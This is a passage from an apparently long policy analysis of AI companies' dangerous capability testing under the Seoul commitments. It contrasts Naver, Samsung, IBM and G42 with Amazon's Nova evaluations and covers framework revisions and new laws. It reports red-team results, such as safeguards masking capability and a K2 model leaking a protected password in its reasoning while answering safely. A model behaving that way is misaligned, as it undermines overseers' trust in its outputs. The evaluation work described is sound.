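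The word "never" is the weak point in this argument, because small models have improved quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. Naver's model has 32 billion parameters and IBM's largest Granite 4.2 has about 30 billion, so small size won't keep either company below a threshold for long.

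Samsung can therefore reasonably skip testing the models that summarise messages on its phones, as long as they stay small and it trains them on ordinary data. Skipping tests is also defensible for IBM's 8B model. The case for it is weak at Naver, whose model may already have passed the best coding models of mid-2024. Running a cheap hazard-related benchmark with each release would show whether a company's models were nearing the threshold, and METR's template adds a forecast of when the company will cross it. Naver's three-month reviews would be frequent enough if they also covered hyperscale models.

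## Did these companies run dangerous capability tests after publishing?

Naver, Samsung, IBM and G42 have all publicly described their safety work since 2024, but none documents a dangerous capability test on its own models in its main safety publications. G42 came closest, with a public leaderboard for biological, chemical and cyber risks. Amazon, another signatory whose models trail the leaders, has published such tests twice, so a company in that position can run them.

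### G42's X-Risks Leaderboard

On 6 February 2025, the day it published its framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, which it described as an open platform for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The leaderboard runs on a "Safety Evaluation Suite" at Inception, the G42 subsidiary behind the Jais series of Arabic language models. G42 had therefore built tools for hazard-related testing before the framework came out, and they covered chemistry, for which the framework sets no threshold.

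The announcement doesn't name any tests, models or scores. Searches for the leaderboard find the announcement but no table of results. The leaderboard may still be online, but it is unclear which models G42 ranked, whether it included its own, or whether anybody still updates it.

G42 gave a hint in its transparency report of October 2025. The report's case study on G42's role in evaluating AI would have been the natural place to mention X-Risks, but G42 describes two other leaderboards there instead. MEDIC scores medical language models on areas such as clinical safety, ethics and medical reasoning. AraGen scores Arabic text for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Neither measures whether a model could help with an attack.

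Elsewhere in the report, G42 mentions new benchmarking work on "misinformation and security-related prompts", which it calls "still developing". This may be the X-Risks project, which G42 had already launched eight months earlier. If it isn't, G42 left its only known dangerous capability project out of a report on its safety work. Either way, the leaderboard had probably become less important to G42 by then.

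The testing suite barely puts G42 at level 2 of the five levels of evidence. To reach level 3, G42 would have to document a test on one of its own models.

### K2 Think, Jais and the promised reviews

G42 had a good opportunity to use the suite when it released K2 Think, a reasoning model, with an Abu Dhabi university in September 2025. *K2-Think* (2025) combines four safety analyses into one "Safety-4" score of 0.75. It reports that the model was good at refusing harmful requests and behaved consistently in conversation. It also found that the model resisted obvious attacks but was weaker against indirect ones.

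The Safety-4 score doesn't move G42 to level 3, because a model with no knowledge of pathogens could score badly on such tests and a model with expert knowledge of virology could score well. A biology or hacking score for K2 Think would move G42 to level 3 if the test and model version were named.

*K2-V2* (2025) describes a similar test of another model with the K2 name. The model's developers compared its private reasoning with its final answers. In one exercise, the model was supposed to protect a password but sometimes wrote it in its reasoning while giving a safe answer. This is a useful finding about leaks, but it doesn't measure dangerous ability, and it would belong in G42's record only if G42 helped build the model.

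G42's transparency report contains no biology or cyber scores for any model. It mentions Jais mainly as a recipient of training data, including 14 billion Arabic tokens (fragments of text) and two Gulf dialects from a work programme in Abu Dhabi. The programme trains people in red teaming as well as data annotation. G42 describes six projects for its 130 annotators, including speech recognition and translation, but none on weapons or hacking. Technical papers on Jais could still contain biology or cyber scores, as could the separate "Responsible AI Compendium" that G42 says it has issued.

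G42 promised an annual transparency report and annual outside reviews. It published the first report eight months after the framework. A second would be due around October 2026, so the lack of an obvious 2026 edition doesn't yet mean G42 has broken its promise.

The outside reviews are harder to confirm. In the October 2025 report, G42 still wrote that it "will conduct" annual external governance audits. The framework's first year ended in February 2026, and a published audit would show whether G42 kept this promise. But a governance audit checks whether committees meet and staff follow procedures, and an auditor could approve both without asking for any test scores.

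G42 also says that its new Model Repository records every risk assessment and testing procedure for each model it develops. The company should therefore be able to easily produce records of any dangerous capability tests it has run, though outsiders can't see them.

### What METR and SaferAI did for G42

METR and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, but G42 doesn't report that either organisation tested a G42 model or checked its test results.

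Advice on a safety framework can spread the vocabulary of testing quickly, because a small team can adopt good definitions in a few months. Running the tests also takes engineers, access to models and experts in each hazard. G42 had at least some of the engineering capacity at its subsidiary Inception. Andrew Jackson led G42's Frontier AI Governance Board and was also Inception's chief executive, so he oversaw compliance while running the subsidiary that would have to be tested. That could have made it easier to get tests done, but it also made outside checks more important.

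### Naver's red team

In its August 2024 post on safety, Naver names only five of the 14 areas in which its red team tested HyperCLOVA X, and none of the five concerns dangerous capabilities. The other nine could include weapons or hacking, especially since Naver's public red-teaming challenge that April included cyberattacks.

Naver's testers provoke the model to see whether it gives a biased, false or irrelevant answer, so even tests in a cyberattack category would provide little evidence of how well HyperCLOVA X could carry out attacks.

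Naver also opened its Future AI Center, which is dedicated to safety research, in January 2024, before the Seoul summit. The centre could give Naver the staff for dangerous capability tests, but Naver doesn't describe any such tests at the centre, so it isn't enough for level 2.

Naver's framework calls for a review of frontier models every three months, so the first would have been due in September 2024 and the ninth in September 2026. Naver probably doesn't have to do these reviews, because it appears to classify HyperCLOVA X as hyperscale rather than frontier. But if it did one and published the method and result, outsiders could see what a review involves.

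Naver is at level 1, based on its framework and the August 2024 post. It would move to level 3 if a technical report on HyperCLOVA X included a hazard-related score, or if South Korea's AI Safety Institute confirmed that it had tested a particular version of the model for dangerous capabilities. A meeting or partnership agreement with the institute wouldn't be enough.

### IBM's certificate

Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the audit firm Schellman has since certified the "AI management system" behind IBM's Granite models. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, data practices and safeguards. The process took less than three months, and Schellman found no violations of the standard.

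The certificate is evidence that IBM has procedures and follows them, but it doesn't show what Granite can do. If those procedures don't include testing whether Granite could help somebody grow a pathogen, IBM can pass the audit without anyone having run that test.

IBM does test Granite in other ways. Gauthier and Leist write that IBM stress-tests the models against "real-world threats" and supports open benchmarks for safety and bias. They don't specify the threats, but they most likely mean attacks on Granite, such as attempts to make it leak data, since IBM sells to banks and hospitals. The phrase could also cover attacks that use Granite.

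IBM also offers Granite Guardian, a set of models that detect risks in prompts and responses. A business can use it to filter what its employees and customers do. But IBM publishes Granite's weights under a permissive licence, so an attacker can run Granite without the filter. The unfiltered capabilities of an open model therefore matter more.

The same post mentions IBM's top-five rank on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, not how safe their models are. The rank makes IBM's silence about dangerous capability tests slightly stronger evidence that it ran none, because a company that discloses more than most would be more likely to mention such a test if it had run one.

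IBM doesn't reach level 1, because in its 2025 post on the Seoul commitments it doesn't name a dangerous capability or say when it would test for one. The certificate doesn't change that. IBM would reach level 3, even without a framework, if the documentation published with a Granite model included a score on a hazard-related benchmark.

### Samsung's Gauss models

Samsung also falls short of level 1, because its framework doesn't promise any dangerous capability tests.

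"Not applicable" is a reasonable entry for a small model that summarises messages, but it is harder to justify for Gauss, Samsung's family of generative models, which includes language and coding models. A general-purpose language model could have hazardous knowledge whether or not Samsung sells it, and a model that writes code could help an attacker.

If a report on Gauss includes a score on a public set of biology or hacking questions, Samsung has tested for dangerous capabilities without promising to, and its level should rise. Samsung's framework gives no reason to expect such a score.

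### How Amazon tested Nova Premier

Amazon signed the Seoul commitments and published its framework for the Paris summit. In July 2025, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, reported tests of the company's most capable model against that framework's three thresholds:

- *Weapons.* The model gives a non-expert enough help, beyond what public tools offer, to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
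- *Hacking.* The model enables a non-expert to find and exploit valuable vulnerabilities in ways that existing tools don't allow.
- *AI research.* The model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models that pose severe risks.

Amazon began with public benchmarks. For weapons, it used WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and two tests of laboratory protocols, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench. The three benchmarks contain 2,589 questions in total. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, January 2026) describes the same tests on a newer model, along with the Virology Capabilities Test.

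| Test | Nova Pro (earlier model) | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% | Not given |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% | Not given |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% | 79% |
| BioLP-Bench | 10–11% | 23% | 24% | 38.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% | 22.1% |

Nova Premier was well behind the leading models. Grok 4, released the same month as Amazon's report, scored about twice as high on BioLP-Bench. But Nova Premier scored above GPT-4o's 20% on that test, so a company using METR's template would have had to start full testing. Amazon doesn't state a score at which a model would cross its thresholds, so the benchmarks alone couldn't show whether Nova Premier had crossed them.

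Amazon therefore hired an outside consultancy, Nemesys Insights, which selected 120 biology questions, leaving out any that appeared word for word in WMDP. Three specialists scored each answer blind. Nova Premier refused 17% of the questions and partly avoided another 18%. It answered the remaining 78 directly, including 44 that the specialists thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers scored 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold.

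To test hacking ability, Amazon gave the model 40 "capture the flag" exercises. The model had more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of the exercises. Amazon's security staff also tried to get it to write malware that could evade detection and to find unknown flaws in open-source software. They concluded that the model met the company's safety requirements.

To test AI research ability, Amazon ran Nova Premier on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. METR reviewed the full transcripts from six of the tasks, rescored the model's work by hand, and found every solution either broken or much worse than the reference solution. It concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold and that better prompting or modest further training probably wouldn't change this.

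### Weaknesses in the first round

The hacking result is the weakest of the three. In one exercise, Nova Premier outlined a way to smuggle malicious code into a program, and Amazon's content filters stopped it before it could write the code. Krishna and colleagues suggest that several other failures came from the model's safety training rather than a lack of knowledge. If so, the exercises partly measured the safeguards. An attacker who got around the filters might do better than the test suggests.

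METR raised a similar problem with simulated research scenarios, in which Amazon had left its filters on. METR recommended repeating some of the scenarios without safeguards, to rule out the possibility that the model was more capable than it had seemed.

In the biology study, Nemesys asked specialists to rate written answers, but Amazon's threshold is about what a non-expert could do with the model's help. Nobody tested whether a novice could use the answers. Nemesys called its analysis exploratory and limited, so Amazon's overall statement that Nova Premier was "safe for public release" was more confident than the biology evidence justified.

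Even with these weaknesses, outsiders know which model Amazon tested, what it scored, who reviewed the results and how the company compared them with its thresholds. They can see the weaknesses only because Amazon published the details. Nova Premier's tests are at level 4.

### The second round led to a change

Nemesys ran a much larger study for Nova 2.0 Lite, with nearly 800 participants. It found that the model was below the overall weapons threshold but gave people meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for related topics.

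That is a level 5 result, because a particular finding led to a particular safeguard. It also shows why a company might test a model it expects to pass. Nova 2.0 Lite passed the overall test, but Amazon still learned something it acted on. Krishna and colleagues don't report the size of the effect or how Nemesys divided the participants into groups, so outsiders can't judge how serious the finding was.

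The hacking tests also became more realistic. Amazon's testers connected the model to practice networks on Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. They first let the model work alone, then gave it extra context where it had failed, and finally had people work with it. METR again reviewed the AI research results, this time with information from Amazon that helped it rule out the possibility that the testers had failed to draw out much of the model's ability. METR relied mainly on results Amazon had chosen to share, so its review wasn't an independent test.

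### Where each company stands

| Company | Documented since 2024 | Level | What could raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | A hazard-testing suite and leaderboard; refusal and jailbreak tests on K2 Think | 2 | A biology or cyber score for K2 Think or Jais |
| Naver | A framework that names severe risks; red teaming for harmful replies | 1 | A published review, or a hazard-related score for HyperCLOVA X |
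| IBM | A certified management system; safety and bias benchmarks for Granite | Below 1 | A hazard-related score in Granite's documentation |
| Samsung | A framework for toxicity, bias and reliability tests | Below 1 for Gauss; not applicable to small phone models | A hazard-related score for Gauss |
| Amazon | Threshold tests on two models, with outside review | 5 | Already at the highest level |

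Amazon has far more money than Naver or G42, so it would be unfair to expect either of them to run an 800-person study. But the first part of Amazon's evaluation used public questions that any of the four companies could test its own model on, so cost can't explain why a company skipped that step. IBM and Samsung are large enough that cost is a poor excuse for skipping even the more expensive steps, although they may reasonably think their models are too weak to justify those steps.

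### Could the companies have tested in private?

The companies might have run dangerous capability tests without publishing the results. The Seoul commitments allow signatories to withhold sensitive information, and a detailed report on a model's knowledge of pathogens could help an attacker. A company might also worry that a poor score would embarrass it, or that any score would lead regulators and journalists to ask questions.

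However, a company can say that it ran a test without publishing the details. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, compared what eight developers disclosed about their tests. It found that Meta reported testing whether Llama 4 could help attackers plan or carry out attacks with biological and chemical weapons, but gave no details of the tests' scope or method. A statement like Meta's is weak evidence, but it reveals nothing dangerous. The institute found no mention of biological, chemical or cyber tests from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Secrecy could explain why they published no scores, but it doesn't explain well why they didn't mention the tests at all.

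If a company's document doesn't mention dangerous capability tests, that is stronger evidence that the company ran none when it would have been likely to mention them there. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a company has tested its models. If a company that had run tests would mention them in the document 80% of the time, finding no mention lowers the chance to about 17% (0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5)). If it would mention them only 30% of the time, the chance falls only to about 41%.

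G42 is closer to the first case. Its transparency report was supposed to share "key safety insights and risk assessments", the company was proud of its framework, and it had already announced a hazard-testing suite. It had good reason to mention a successful test of its own model, so by October 2025 it probably hadn't run one it considered worth reporting. It could have run one since.

Naver and Samsung are closer to the second case. Naver wrote its August 2024 post for a general audience, only two months after publishing its framework, and Samsung's document describes a process without reporting results, so the lack of reported tests is weak evidence that they haven't run any. IBM falls in between, because it likes to publicise its transparency but was writing about a certificate.

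A private test would still count as diffusion, since the company would have learned how to run it and could act on the result. Any of the four companies could document such a test without publishing dangerous details by naming the model, the type of test, the date and an outside organisation willing to confirm it took place.

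## Did the frameworks shape the treatment of later models?

None of the four companies has documented a dangerous capability test on its own models. That would matter less if their frameworks governed how they treated later, stronger models, as the precedent argument from the Seoul summit predicts. By October 2026 there is some evidence to test that prediction, because Naver has rewritten its framework and the European Union, California and South Korea have laws on advanced AI in force.

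### How an empty promise can come to bind

A company that publishes a strict rule while its models are weak gives up nothing at the time, so its managers have little reason to fight over the wording. If a later model triggers the rule, the company must either obey it or break it in public.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with the email assistant, promised in 2024 to withhold any model that matches expert virologists on a named test, though nobody there expected this to matter. In 2027 one of its models reaches that score, and a journalist, a customer or one of Larkfield's own engineers quotes the promise. Larkfield now has to explain itself, which it wouldn't have to do if it had made no written promise.

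The best-known evidence for this comes from human rights treaties. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui asked whether governments that ratified such treaties became less repressive. They used yearly ratings from 1976 to 1999 of how much governments killed, tortured, abducted or imprisoned people for political reasons. Ratification alone brought no improvement, and repression sometimes got worse afterwards. Many governments had apparently signed only for appearances. But governments whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations tended to treat people better. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue this is because the treaties made human rights a legitimate standard, which activists could then use against governments, including those that had signed insincerely.

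The data cover treaties, memberships and repression, but not activists citing a treaty against a government, so that step is an interpretation. Countries with many such memberships may also be more open for other reasons, although the analysis controls for several, including democracy and income. If the interpretation is right, signing a treaty does little by itself, and its effect depends on outsiders who read the text and can apply pressure.

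The Soviet Union, for example, promised to respect human rights when it signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to report violations. The authorities jailed many of them, so even activists who could quote the promise couldn't make the government keep it.

Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen make a related argument about companies in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR). They argue that a gap between what a company announces and what it does can be useful. Managers who announce an ideal raise expectations among employees and the public, and may then feel obliged to move toward it. They also argue that companies would aim lower if they could talk only about what they had already achieved. The paper is theoretical and contains no measurements, so it gives a reason to think talk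 can change a company but no estimate of how often it does.

### Why a cheap promise may stay cheap

The obvious objection is that a company can easily rewrite its safety framework by publishing a new version. Governments can't change their treaty obligations so easily. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main human rights treaties, has no withdrawal clause, and when North Korea tried to leave in 1997, the United Nations told it that it needed the consent of every other party. The Seoul commitments require signatories to publish a safety framework but contain no rule about weakening one.

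A company also has the strongest motive to rewrite a rule when following it becomes a burden, which is when the precedent is supposed to work. Some rewriting is good, because companies wrote their first frameworks before they knew much about testing, and a rule that made sense in 2024 may be useless two years later. The precedent argument still holds after a revision if the company keeps the duty or replaces it with one at least as demanding.

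### What Naver changed in 2026

Naver published version 2.0 of its framework on 7 July 2026. Naver (2024) had announced the original as "a more detailed AI Safety Framework", following its ethics principles of 2021 and an ethics review process of 2022. Naver (2026) calls the original "NAVER ASF Beta", but it seems to have added "Beta" afterwards, since the word doesn't appear in the version it posted in August 2024 or in the PDF of the 2024 text that it still hosts.

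Naver's new framework covers services instead of models, and the company gives three reasons. It now builds AI into its search, shopping and other products, a strategy it calls "On-Service AI". Its services often combine several models, some from other companies. And South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

| | 2024 framework | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What Naver classifies | AI systems, by technological level and by purpose | Services, by domain and breadth of use |
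| Regular review | Frontier models every three months | Evaluation before and after launch, with no interval |
| Early trigger | Sixfold rise in performance | None |
| Loss of control | One of two main risk categories | Not mentioned |
| Weapons | Biochemical weapons named | None named |
| "Special" uses | Biochemical weaponisation given as the example | "High-Impact AI" as the AI Basic Act defines it |
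| Strictest outcome | Do not deploy | Assess impact before launch and keep evaluating afterwards |
| Access limited to authorised users | For special uses with a low need for guardrails | Not mentioned |

Version 2.0 still covers misuse, which Naver has refined into risks that may arise within its services, and it includes protecting life and physical safety among its values. But it drops most of the 2024 text's specific provisions on severe risks and has no replacement for the quarterly review or the sixfold trigger. Naver seems to have classed HyperCLOVA X as hyperscale rather than frontier, so it probably dropped the frontier review requirement before it had applied to any model.

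The loss of control category also disappeared, at a time when Naver was introducing agents that act on a user's behalf. In the last chapter, Naver acknowledges that AI services increasingly "autonomously reason and act within the scope delegated by users" and promises to examine risks that "need to be newly defined". This could eventually bring the category back, but Naver sets no date or test.

The change to the rule against deployment is the most important, because that rule was the strictest Naver had written. Under the old matrix, Naver would not deploy a special-purpose system with a high need for guardrails. In the corresponding cell of the new matrix, Naver conducts "a pre-launch impact assessment" and continues its evaluations after launch, which implies that the service will launch. Elsewhere Naver writes that it uses evaluation results to decide whether a service meets its safety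 standards. A service that failed would presumably not launch, but Naver doesn't commit to that.

"Special" now also has a different meaning. It refers to High-Impact AI under the Korean act, which covers uses such as health care, hiring, loan decisions and energy supply, where a bad automated decision could seriously harm somebody. These uses are reasonable to regulate, and they affect far more of Naver's users than bioweapons do. But the ability to help somebody grow a pathogen wouldn't make a chatbot a special case.

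In its December 2025 survey, METR found that Naver's framework had five of the nine elements METR lists as common, including a condition for halting deployment and a frequency of evaluation. Version 2.0 has neither, so at most three of the five remain. Naver has also fallen below level 1 of the five levels of evidence, unless the old text still applies.

The 2024 framework may still apply. Naver's hosted PDF of it names the AI Safety Center as its manager, and that centre opened in March 2026, so Naver must have reissued the old text after that date. Naver doesn't explain in either document how the two relate, and it nowhere states that it has cancelled the frontier reviews. Still, companies normally label a product "Beta" and its replacement "2.0".

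### Did anybody notice?

Naver presented version 2.0 at a forum in Seoul on 8 July. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reports that the company described the change as a move from a single standard centred on performance to one that includes context, use cases and impact. That description understates the 2024 text, whose misuse matrix already covered use cases.

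Lee's article treats the revision as an expansion and doesn't mention the quarterly reviews or the rule against deployment. By contrast, when xAI dropped thresholds from its draft framework, a critical blog in the frontier safety debate objected. Naver gets much less of this attention, at least in English. If Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui are right that outsiders turn empty promises into real ones, a company far behind the frontier is hard to hold to its commitments, because few people read its framework closely enough to notice that a paragraph is gone.

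### What Naver built instead

Naver's newer framework also adds an explicit duty for service teams to follow the guidance of its AI Safety Center, a dedicated team under the chief corporate responsibility officer. The centre is the middle layer of three, between the staff who build and run services and the board of directors, which makes the final decisions. The layers are partly a new name for an old arrangement, since the 2024 framework already had a Future AI Center, a risk working group and a board committee.

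The new review process, CHEC 2.0 ("Consultation on Human-centered AI's Ethics and Safety Considerations"), adds safety to the ethics review of its 2022 predecessor and covers a service from planning until after launch. Naver applied it from design to release on AI Tab, which it launched in June 2026. This is the clearest case of Naver's safety policy reaching a later product.

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen would have expected something like this. Naver talked about safety in 2024, and two years later it had a safety team and a process that its product staff must go through. In the PDF of the 2024 text, Naver even promises to build the framework into CHEC. The promise is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is in a closing chapter that the August 2024 web page lacks, and Naver may have written that chapter later, when CHEC 2.0 was already under way.

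A progress report in September 2026 gave more detail. The Korean journalist 정 reports in *네이버, AI 안전성 관리 체계 'ASF 2.0' 공개* that Naver now sorts the risks of AI services into 110 items and has a toolkit that scores answers for harmfulness and usability. Some of the 110 items could concern weapons or hacking. But the toolkit scores only a service's answers, so a model with dangerous knowledge would do well on it by refusing harmful requests.

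Because the matrix focuses on services, it also offers no way to classify a model that has no service. Naver published the weights of its 32-billion-parameter model, HyperCLOVA X SEED Think, so anyone who downloads the model can run it without a Naver service. The AI Safety Center could still review open releases, since it is supposed to examine safety "from the model to the service".

유 (2026), in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*, describes Naver, Kakao (another large Korean internet company), OpenAI and Google DeepMind as extending safety management from models to services and agents. OpenAI and DeepMind also use outside evaluation and tests for specific risks. They added the work on services to their dangerous capability testing, while Naver replaced a promise to review models with it.

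### A model built to attack

Naver will soon have a model for which the old rule would have mattered. Naver Cloud and LG planned to start jointly developing a cybersecurity model on 18 September 2026, 박 (2026) reported in *네이버-LG, 18일 보안 특화 AI 개발 착수…“세계 1위 도전*. The model will specialise in both attack and defence. The partners intend to train two models on the same security data in different ways and check them against each other to improve both. They aim to build the best security AI in the world.

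Under the 2024 matrix, Naver would first have had to decide whether hacking counts as a special purpose, like biochemical weaponisation. If it does, Naver could have offered the model only to authorised users, or not at all if the need for guardrails was high. Withholding the model under that rule would have kept a useful tool from people who defend hospitals and banks. Naver would have had a good reason to soften the rule, but it would have had to do so publicly and explain what would replace it.

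Version 2.0 makes this easier. Attacking software isn't on the Korean act's list of high-impact uses, although a tool that protects a power grid might qualify. As a narrow service in the general domain, the model would probably need only safety measures that suit its context. There is no evidence that Naver dropped the old rule with this project in mind, but the rule was gone before its first serious test, as the objection about easily made promises predicts.

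The project may also lead Naver to run the tests that its frameworks never required. The consortium has a team for evaluation and verification, and it can't build a leading attack model without measuring how well the model attacks. If Naver publishes those scores with the model's name and version, it will reach level 3 of the evidence. But the practice would have come from the commercial project rather than from the promise Naver made at Seoul.

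### G42's three phases

G42 has done at least part of the governance work in its first phase, setting up an approval committee and a model repository. The capability definitions were due by August 2025. G42 may have refined them internally, but there is no public sign that it has revised the framework. In December 2025, ten months after the framework was published, METR was still quoting its "initial list" of two thresholds. METR used updated versions of several other companies' frameworks in that edition, so it would probably have used a new one from G42.

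K2 Think came out during the second phase, and its refusal and jailbreak tests fit the red teaming G42 had scheduled for those months. The third phase began in February 2026, but G42 hasn't published the outside review that would be the best evidence for it.

The phased plan is reflected in G42's committees and records, but there is no evidence that its thresholds affected a decision about a model. G42's text is at least still in place, and it is specific enough that people could quote it if G42 trains a stronger model.

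### Samsung and IBM kept what they had

Samsung's framework is still in place. *Implementing our AI Ethics Principles*, a Samsung web page last updated on 26 June 2026, adds that a council of several departments oversees AI development and that important issues go to a committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung's safety checks cover risks including misuse, leaks of personal information, bias and "dangerous information". The last of these could include advice on weapons, but Samsung gives no test or threshold for it.

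The page also describes the framework as part of fulfilling the "Seoul AI Business Pledge" and doesn't mention the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Business Pledge didn't require a framework for severe risks. Samsung may have mixed up the names, since it made both promises at the same summit. But a company that links its framework to the wrong promise is unlikely to return to the right one when it trains a stronger model, and critics would first have to point out that the commitments exist.

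As far as the public record shows, IBM hasn't published a successor to its February 2025 post. The later certificate for Granite's management system doesn't replace that post. Neither company wrote a rule about dangerous capabilities that a later model could trigger, so neither case offers much support for the precedent argument.

### The European rule on unreached thresholds

Lawmakers now require some developers to make something close to a below-threshold claim. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

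Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one "that has not been reached by the model". When a model reaches the top tier, the developer therefore has to add a higher one. The developer also needs evidence about the model to know that a tier is unreached, and claims in the voluntary frameworks that a model was below a threshold often lacked such evidence.

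G42's two thresholds would meet part of this standard, because they concern capabilities and G42's models probably haven't reached them. But G42 would need to explain how it measures whether an attack "could cause critical damage". Naver's version 2.0 has no tiers for models, so it would not meet the standard.

### California and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies its framework duties only to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires such a company to describe how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk, but doesn't require it to set a threshold that its models haven't yet reached.

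SB 53 deals more directly with companies rewriting their frameworks. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so failing to follow it is illegal. The developer can still change the text, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification. Naver published its new framework and gave general reasons for it, but never explained why it had removed the rule against deployment. SB 53 would have required a covered developer to explain that change.

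A decree under South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the cut-off at 10^26 operations and adds further criteria. Developers of systems above the cut-off must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The act has no equivalent of the European unreached tier.

None of the four companies is known to have trained a model above any of these cut-offs. Training an ordinary language model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so Naver's 32-billion-parameter model would have needed about 52 trillion tokens to reach the European cut-off (10^25 ÷ (6 × 32 billion)), and ten times as many to reach the Korean or Californian one. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion. The estimate is almost the same for IBM's Granite, which has 30 billion parameters. It leaves out later stages of training,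 and Naver or G42 could have larger models that they haven't described, but the published models are well below the cut-offs.

| Rule | Cut-off for duties on severe risks | Reach among the four companies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Presumption above 10^25 operations | No known model; IBM has signed the Code |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | No known model, although IBM, Samsung and Naver earn enough |
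| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 operations, plus further criteria | No known model; other parts of the act cover high-impact uses and AI-generated content |

IBM is the exception. It signed the European Code in 2025, so Measure 4.1 would apply to it if a Granite model entered the systemic-risk class. That commits IBM to more than its post about the Seoul commitments did, but only for models in that class.

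Compute cut-offs also miss companies that adapt a strong open-weight model, which could be the fastest way for a company behind the frontier to advance. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could use far less than that and not take on the duties of the developer that trained the model.

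### Did the frameworks influence the laws?

The European and Californian provisions resemble the excerpts from company frameworks that METR prints beside them. That doesn't show that lawmakers copied the companies, and the four companies are unlikely to have made much difference. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks with capability thresholds before the Seoul summit. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks it surveyed, and only G42's came from these four. Without G42, the count would have been eight of eleven.

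The joint promise that companies made at the Seoul summit is a more plausible influence on these laws than any of the four documents. Every signatory agreed to set thresholds, and the European Union and South Korea both took part in the summit. A lawmaker could cite a norm that sixteen companies had accepted, including two from Korea, without reading what Samsung or IBM later published. No public evidence shows that anyone drafting these laws relied on that norm.

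In Naver's case, Korea's AI Basic Act clearly influenced the framework. Naver lists the act among its reasons for rewriting the framework and uses the act's definition of High-Impact AI for its special domain. But it doesn't mention the act's duties for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Naver trains such a model, Korean law will require it to assess the model's risks, and its current framework has no procedure for doing so.

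## Do these documents inflate the count of companies that test?

Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, and fourteen of them have published a document that METR links to those commitments. Twelve of the documents are frameworks for severe risks. Public records show dangerous capability tests at only about six of the companies. Testing therefore seems much more widespread if a writer counts signatures or documents instead of companies with tests on record.

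### Where the number twelve comes from

METR's list, the best known, includes a company if it has published a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, signatories promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks", and METR's criterion follows that wording. By December 2025 the list had twelve companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA. An earlier version had eleven and put NVIDIA among the companies that had promised a framework but not yet published one.

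METR leaves out IBM because the company summarised its existing governance without publishing a framework for severe risks. It mentions Samsung's framework separately, as one for on-device AI. Neither text deals with the harms that the other twelve were supposed to address. But in a footnote to its comparison of the frameworks, METR writes that IBM and Samsung published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments, and including those brings the count to fourteen.

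The remaining six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai in China, Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. None appears to have published one since. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. There is less evidence about the other four, but METR's *Featured Research* page still referred to twelve published policies in May 2026.

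A company could also have a framework that outsiders can't read. The European Code of Practice requires signatories with systemic-risk models to give the EU's AI Office their full framework, but they only have to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

### From a signature to a test

With METR's nine common elements, readers can follow the signatories step by step from a signature toward a commitment to test properly.

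| What the company has done | Signatories | Share of 20 | Who drops out here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the Seoul commitments | 20 | 100% | |
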